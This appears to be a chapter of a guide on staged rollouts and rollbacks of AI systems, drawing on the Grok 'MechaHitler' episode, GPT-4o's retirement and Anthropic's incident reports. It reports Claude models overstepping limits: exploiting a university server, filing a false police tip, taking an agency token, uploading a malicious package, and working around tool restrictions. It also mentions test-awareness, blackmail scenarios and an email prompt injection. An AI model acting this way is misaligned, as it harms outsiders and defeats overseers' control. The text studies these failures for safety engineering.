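A rehearsal for an assistant should therefore cover all eight entries at a busy hour, with real memory. The team can rehearse on staff first, then on a random 1% of users. Rehearsing on everyone would change the assistant's personality twice for no reason users could see. The team should also practise restarting the learning loop from a checkpoint that predates the fault, leaving out the faulty version's conversations.

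### Grok in July 2025

Grok answers posts on X when users mention it by name. According to xAI's statement, engineers updated code that feeds into this service at about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, 2025. The update accidentally added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt, including instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic replies, some of them unprompted, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The language model had not changed, and xAI's other services worked normally.

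xAI noticed the replies on the morning of July 8 and began to investigate immediately. It disabled Grok on X at 3:13 PM, about 16 hours after the update and at least three hours after noticing the problem. Under Google's rule, the engineers would have reversed the previous night's update first and looked for the cause afterwards. xAI's statement does not mention any attempt to do so.

The company also tried partial measures. PinkNews' *Musk’s AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts after Grok rebrands itself* (2025) reported that it deleted posts and limited Grok to replying with images. The company also said it had begun blocking hate speech before Grok posted it. Outsiders could only guess at the cause. The computer scientist Talia Ringer, quoted in Value The Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, thought xAI would probably have to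 retrain the model and that filters and prompt changes were "Band-Aids".

xAI instead found the three harmful lines through ablation. It deleted the whole set of added instructions, removed the outdated code and restructured the system around it. Before bringing Grok back, it ran further tests, including simulations of the posts and threads that had set off the worst replies. Afterwards it added monitoring and pre-release checks, which it did not describe in detail, and promised to publish the new system prompt. Publishing the prompt is welcome, but the fault came from code that added text to it, so outsiders would notice a repeat only if xAI published everything the model receives.

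The trouble may have started before the July 7 update. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". If that line contributed, reversing only the July 7 update would have left part of the cause in place. When engineers aren't sure which change caused a problem, they should go back to a version from before the earliest suspected change.

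The episode also affected a later model, Grok 4. About a week afterwards, xAI said that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI changed the prompts again (Willison, 2025). If an assistant can search the web, the check after a rollback should include questions about the incident itself.

### When users want the old version back

Users lose something in a rollback even when it makes them safer. They may lose features or a manner they have come to like in the system, and prompts they adapted to the new version may work less well. The best-known protest followed an upgrade, but a company can expect a similar reaction when a rollback takes away a version that people are attached to.

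On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT without notice. Old conversations opened in the nearest GPT-5 model. Users said the change had disrupted their routines, and some cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. On August 8, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, and by August 12 all paying users could select it. Altman admitted that OpenAI had "for sure underestimated" how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities (Thurrott, *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*).

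A technical fault caused some of the early anger. The software that chooses which GPT-5 model answers each question in ChatGPT broke for part of launch day. In a post reproduced by Willison (2025), Altman said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". A count of first-day complaints would therefore have included both people who missed GPT-4o and people affected by the fault, without separating them.

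OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back only for paying users. On January 29, OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and had preferred the model's warmth. It had since added personality controls to newer models. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, after 15 days' notice. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but that figure understates demand among people who had the choice, because only paying users could select it.

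People kept using GPT-4o after its retirement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users built their own substitutes. Developers can still use the model through the API until January 14, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). A company that withdraws a model for safety reasons has to end API access too, or some of the most attached users will move to products without the company's safeguards. In October 2026, campaigners were asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

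#### Grief after a chatbot changes

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about ChatGPT and Replika, a companion app. They compared posts from the 30 days before and after two updates, classifying each post by its tone, its main emotion, and whether it mentioned loss or mental health (Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*). The updates were the launch of GPT-5 and the removal of erotic roleplay from Replika in February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children.

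| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after it | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Posts expressing sadness and anger about loss also increased.

The study gives good evidence that some people grieve, but it can't show how many. De Freitas notes that Reddit users are probably heavier users than most, and that words such as "depressed" in a post are not a diagnosis. The comparison also has no concurrent control, and different people may have been posting before and after the change. If a forum had 1,000 posts, 200 of them negative, and upset newcomers added 194 negative posts, the negative share would rise from 20% to 33% without any regular user becoming unhappier.

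An experiment with ordinary users had very different results. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness, and the difference remained two weeks after people resumed using AI. People who took the longer break also spent more time with others, partly because they asked them for help they would otherwise have got from AI. But 84.4% of the participants mostly used AI for productivity, and all of them knew the break would end, so someone who permanently loses an AI companion may react quite differently.

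#### Is protest a reason to reverse the decision?

One view is that users know things the company doesn't. They use an assistant for purposes that no test covers, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version that had done well on its metrics because of their complaints. Users' distress at losing a version is also a harm in itself, even if the company thinks their attachment to it was unwise. On this view, a large protest after a rollback suggests that the company misjudged what it was taking away.

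The opposing view is that the fault itself may cause the protest. The more an assistant flatters people and encourages them to depend on it, the more they will object when they lose it. Shortly before GPT-5's launch, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. People who are better off without the old version also have little reason to post about it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits* (2025) reports that the strength of users' attachment made Altman uneasy.

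The second view is more convincing about whether to roll back, because a company can't judge from the number of protesters whether the version they want is safe. But the first view is a better guide to how to carry out the rollback. A company should read a sample of the complaints and sort them by reason. Reports of broken features or wrong answers are evidence against the restored version and may justify a fix. For complaints about lost work, the company should offer a way to export it, and for complaints about lost warmth, a gentler transition or a friendlier tone, provided tests show no increase in sycophancy.

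If the danger is not immediate, the company can give notice and let people save their conversations, but it has to check that these arrangements work. On July 15, 2026, at least two Chinese platforms removed companions that users had created, as new rules against encouraging emotional dependence took effect. *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (姜, 2026) describes a student who saw the notice on July 3 but could not transfer her conversations because another user had created the character. It also describes a restaurant owner, Cheng Yu, who knew the date but had not thought about saying goodbye. She was discussing dinner with her companion when she learned from a system message that it had been deleted.

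## Harm that a rollback does not undo

A rollback changes what a system does next, but it can't recall a payment or make people forget what they have read. Lonkar gives the same warning about the framework for self-updating agents. How much a company can still repair depends on where the harm has spread.

### Why restoring the old version is not enough

A rollback does not undo actions an agent has already taken. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 built a malicious software package and uploaded it to a public site. Real systems then downloaded it, according to Open's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET*. Withdrawing the model would stop it from uploading another package, but the owners of the affected systems would still have to remove the one they had.

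Sometimes a person has already acted on an assistant's answer before the rollback. An assistant might tell a man that he can stop taking his blood thinner, and he stops. The company then restores the earlier version, which would give him a better answer, but he thinks the question is settled and doesn't ask again. A changed belief is even harder to correct. Sharma and colleagues' study included people who still held the false beliefs they had acted on.

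A rollback also cannot undo a data leak. Qi and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant connected to a company's email and documents. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant could then expose sensitive data without the recipient clicking anything. A patch closed the flaw, but a patch cannot retrieve files that an attacker has already copied. The owner of a leaked password can make it useless by replacing it, but there is no such remedy for a leaked diagnosis.

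A faulty version's output can also end up in the training data of later models. If a coding assistant spends two weeks writing code that stores passwords unsafely, some programmers will publish that code. A year later, another company may train a new model on it, along with millions of other files collected from the web. The assistant's developer can keep its own logs of the faulty version out of training because it labelled them, but nobody labelled the public copies.

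Published weights are the extreme case, because downloaded copies run without any connection to the developer. If the developer finds that the model gives dangerous help, it can delete the file and publish a safer one, but people who want the dangerous help will keep the old file. The developer also can't limit publication to 1% of users first, since one download is enough for copies to spread. It can instead offer the model through an API first and publish the weights only if that goes well. If OpenAI published GPT-4o's weights, as some campaigners want, nobody could withdraw that version.

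### Anthropic's October 2026 report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers four kinds of action that Claude took on real websites and systems. The detailed cases came from ordinary tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms, according to 박정환's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary for software developers.

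| What Claude did | Example | What replacing the model would leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Ran commands on other people's servers | Mythos Preview could not reach a tool that a university hosted, so it found a flaw in a script on the university's server and ran its calculations there | The flaw, and a server that the university has to check |
| Submitted sensitive forms | Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip about a murder | A false record |
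| Got round a token or a fee | Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and searched the database without paying | An unpaid fee, and a token that the agency should replace |
| Got round limits in its own web tool | Opus 5, Mythos 5 and other models used free services to shorten web addresses that were too long for the tool | Links on somebody else's service |

Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't finish a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies, so Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency.

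#### The false tip

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the police case. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

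At 11:27 PM on July 18, the model reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description. It submitted the form with the name and contact fields empty. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone.

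Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. The harm was small, but not because of any of Anthropic's controls. If the tip had got through, detectives might have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist.

Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say they heard about it on October 7. According to a note in Anthropic's report, the company shared the finding on October 8, once its technical review was complete. The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

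#### Why a canary would have ended too soon

A two-day canary starting on the night of the tip would have ended 70 days before Anthropic found it. Even the 31-day schedule described earlier would have given everyone the model by mid-August, almost six weeks before the discovery.

The comparison makes canaries look a little worse than it should, because Anthropic was running an automated test and nobody was monitoring this model to decide whether to release it. Anthropic began reviewing old transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests and widening the search later, so the 72 days partly reflect how long these records went unread. A team that checked a canary's action log every evening could have found the tip the next day.

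But the team would have had to look for it, because the form worked and the software reported no error. There was also no user to press thumbs-down. The people who could have been harmed were police officers and a victim's family, who were in neither the canary group nor the control group. Most of the rollback triggers in earlier sections depend on what users say or do, so they are poor at detecting harm to anyone else. The company needs a log of every action that reaches an outside system, and an address where outsiders can complain. The operator of one link-shortening service did report Claude's behaviour, although Anthropic had already found it.

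Anthropic took longer to discover another break-in, which happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three break-ins to real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts, which revealed the January break-in in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. It found no other case as serious.

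This is a good reason to keep logs long after a canary ends. It also illustrates why outsiders hesitate to rely on a company's own search. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the October disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

### Failures that staged exposure may never show

#### Rare situations

A canary tests only the situations that arise while it runs. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published results for Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 2 in a million of the model's outputs. At that rate, if each of the 20,000 conversations in the 1% stage had ten replies, the company should expect fewer than one case during that stage.

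Even when the average rate is this low, the behaviour can be common in a particular situation. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 runs. Few customers will create those conditions in a given week, but one eventually might.

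Anthropic runs a single evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, which can reveal something that Claude does once in 500 attempts. This repetition helps only with situations that testers have already thought of and written tasks for.

#### Behaviour that depends on recognising a test

A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can pass every stage before the canary and then misbehave with the first real users. The canary is less exposed to this problem because its users are real, but a model may also behave differently in circumstances that arise only later, such as when a customer connects it to a bank account. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among other limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find than it expects.

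A model can also mistake real systems for a simulation. Before Mythos 5 uploaded the hostile package, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and "not okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct, and some security certificates came from issuers it did not recognise.

Clearer signs that the setting was real might not have prevented these incidents. When Anthropic edited a transcript from them to make this more obvious, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

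#### Faults in every available version

Rollback depends on some earlier version having been good. Several Claude models used link shorteners to get around the same limit, and both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 ran commands on other people's servers. A canary test comparing two such models could show no difference.

Rolling back to an older model can make things worse. In Claude Code tests where testers had written the start of the model's response, Mythos Preview acted destructively 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for the older Opus 4.6. Changing provider does not guarantee safer behaviour either. In the UK's safety tests, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took 19 actions to try to hack third parties, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

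Developers can reduce a fault through training, but the next one may look different. Anthropic researchers found frontier models resorting to blackmail and corporate espionage in invented scenarios. The company has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but newer case studies include an agent that altered records and another that hid a code change.

When there is no good version to return to, a company has to remove the ability instead. In October, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This makes testing less realistic, because web search is hard to imitate offline. Scores from offline tests also can't be compared with other companies' results.

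### Remedies and what they cost

#### Permissions that widen with each stage

As a company gives the new version to more people, it can also allow the version to do more. The stages for the travel company's booking assistant might look like this.

| Stage | What the new version may do |
|---|---|
| Replay and shadow traffic | Use simulated tools |
| Staff | Search, and prepare bookings for a person to submit |
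| Volunteers and random 1% | Place free holds on seats and rooms |
| Random 5% | Buy refundable tickets once the customer confirms |
| Random 25% | Buy any ticket below a price limit once the customer confirms |
| Everyone | Whatever the old version was allowed to do |

Restricting a new version's permissions in the early stages means those stages provide no evidence about how it will use the permissions it gets later. A version that has only held seats hasn't been tested with a credit card, so the 5% stage is the first real test of payments and needs its full week. The restriction also makes the comparison with the control unfair, because customers will prefer an assistant that can finish the booking. The company therefore has to restrict the control in the same way, which makes the service worse for customers who aren't using the new version.

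A persistent model may try to get around a restriction, so a rule in the prompt is weak protection. Lonkar recommends fixed technical checks, such as a list of permitted tools and limits on network access. Classifiers may help to sort cases, but under the framework, they can't be the only barrier where a violation would be unacceptable.

#### Reversible actions first

An agent can move files to a holding folder instead of deleting them, save an email as a draft, or choose a ticket with free cancellation. For most everyday tasks, this is the protection that takes the least effort, though such tickets cost more, and a file the user wanted deleted for privacy still exists. An action that is reversible for the user may not be for others. If the agent holds the last two seats on a flight for a day, a family that wanted them may have made other plans by the time it releases them.

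#### Delays and approval

For actions that nobody can reverse, the company can add a delay, a person's approval or both. If 2% of a million daily conversations lead to such an action, and each approval takes 30 seconds, reviewers need

20,000 × 30 seconds ≈ 167 hours a day,

or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. During a 1% canary, one person could do it in under two hours. Approval is therefore much easier to afford during a rollout than afterwards, and reviewers who see hundreds of harmless requests a day may start approving them without reading. Asking the customer to approve is cheaper, but the customer may not know what the action will do to somebody else.

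A delay helps only if something checks the action in the meantime. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so each false alarm destroys legitimate work. Anthropic says its newer tooling blocked every case in the October report, but those cases were already known, so the result is weak evidence that the tooling would block new ones.

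#### Compensating actions

A compensating action offsets harm that a company cannot reverse. For example, the company might refund a ticket, replace a leaked password or write to people who received bad medical advice. It can reach everyone affected only if its logs identify them, which means keeping more personal data for longer. A correction can also frighten people who had ignored the advice, and it goes only to the person who asked, who may already have passed the advice on to a parent.

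The compensating action for harm to outsiders usually begins with telling them about it. This takes staff time and brings bad publicity, so the company should decide before launch how quickly it will tell them. Anthropic discovered the false tip nine days before the police say they learned of it.

#### Longer observation

A company can keep the canary small for longer, or it can release the version to everyone and keep searching old records for faults. A 1% canary that ran for 72 days, the time the false tip went unnoticed, would involve 720,000 conversations and delay every improvement in the new version by more than two months. Searching old records doesn't delay the release, but everyone has the version by the time the company finds a fault. It also takes a great deal of computing and conflicts with promises to delete conversations. Observing a small group for longer is worth the delay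 when the company expects a slow harm, but the group may be too small to reveal a rare one however long the canary runs.

### Is 1% of users too many?

The argument for exposing a small share of users first is that no other test involves real people. Replay, for example, badly underestimated calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, and only real use revealed the error. A company that refuses to expose 1% of its users will run the same experiment on all of them at once, if it releases the model at all. Delay can also cause harm, since the new version may fix a danger in the old one. Where each failure hurts one person, a 1% stage cuts the daily harm to a hundredth of what a full release would cause, and the company can compensate the people it hurts.

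The opposing argument is that some harms are just as severe when few people have the update, as when a skilled attacker happens to be in the canary. If such a harm occurs once in a million conversations, the 1% stage of the earlier schedule, with its 20,000 conversations, has a 2% chance of producing a case, so it will almost certainly look safe. By the end of the 25% stage, after 2.12 million conversations, the chance is 88%. Live use would give no reason to stop the rollout until it had caused the disaster that the rollout was supposed to prevent. The potential victims also include people who have never used the product and gain nothing from the test.

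The second argument is right about severe harms, but a company can still use canaries for models that might cause them by blocking the dangerous action and counting how often the new version attempts it. If the booking assistant cannot pay without confirmation, the log records every attempt and no customer loses money. An agent that tries to submit a tip in a closed copy of the police website reveals the same fault as one that submits a real tip. Similarly, a classifier can withhold answers that contain dangerous instructions and record the requests.

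This works only if the company knows what to block and the block holds. The company should therefore try to break the block in a closed environment before releasing the model to the public, then use the canary to measure how often users test it. If the company can neither block a catastrophic harm nor recognise it, even a canary of 0.1% of users is too large.
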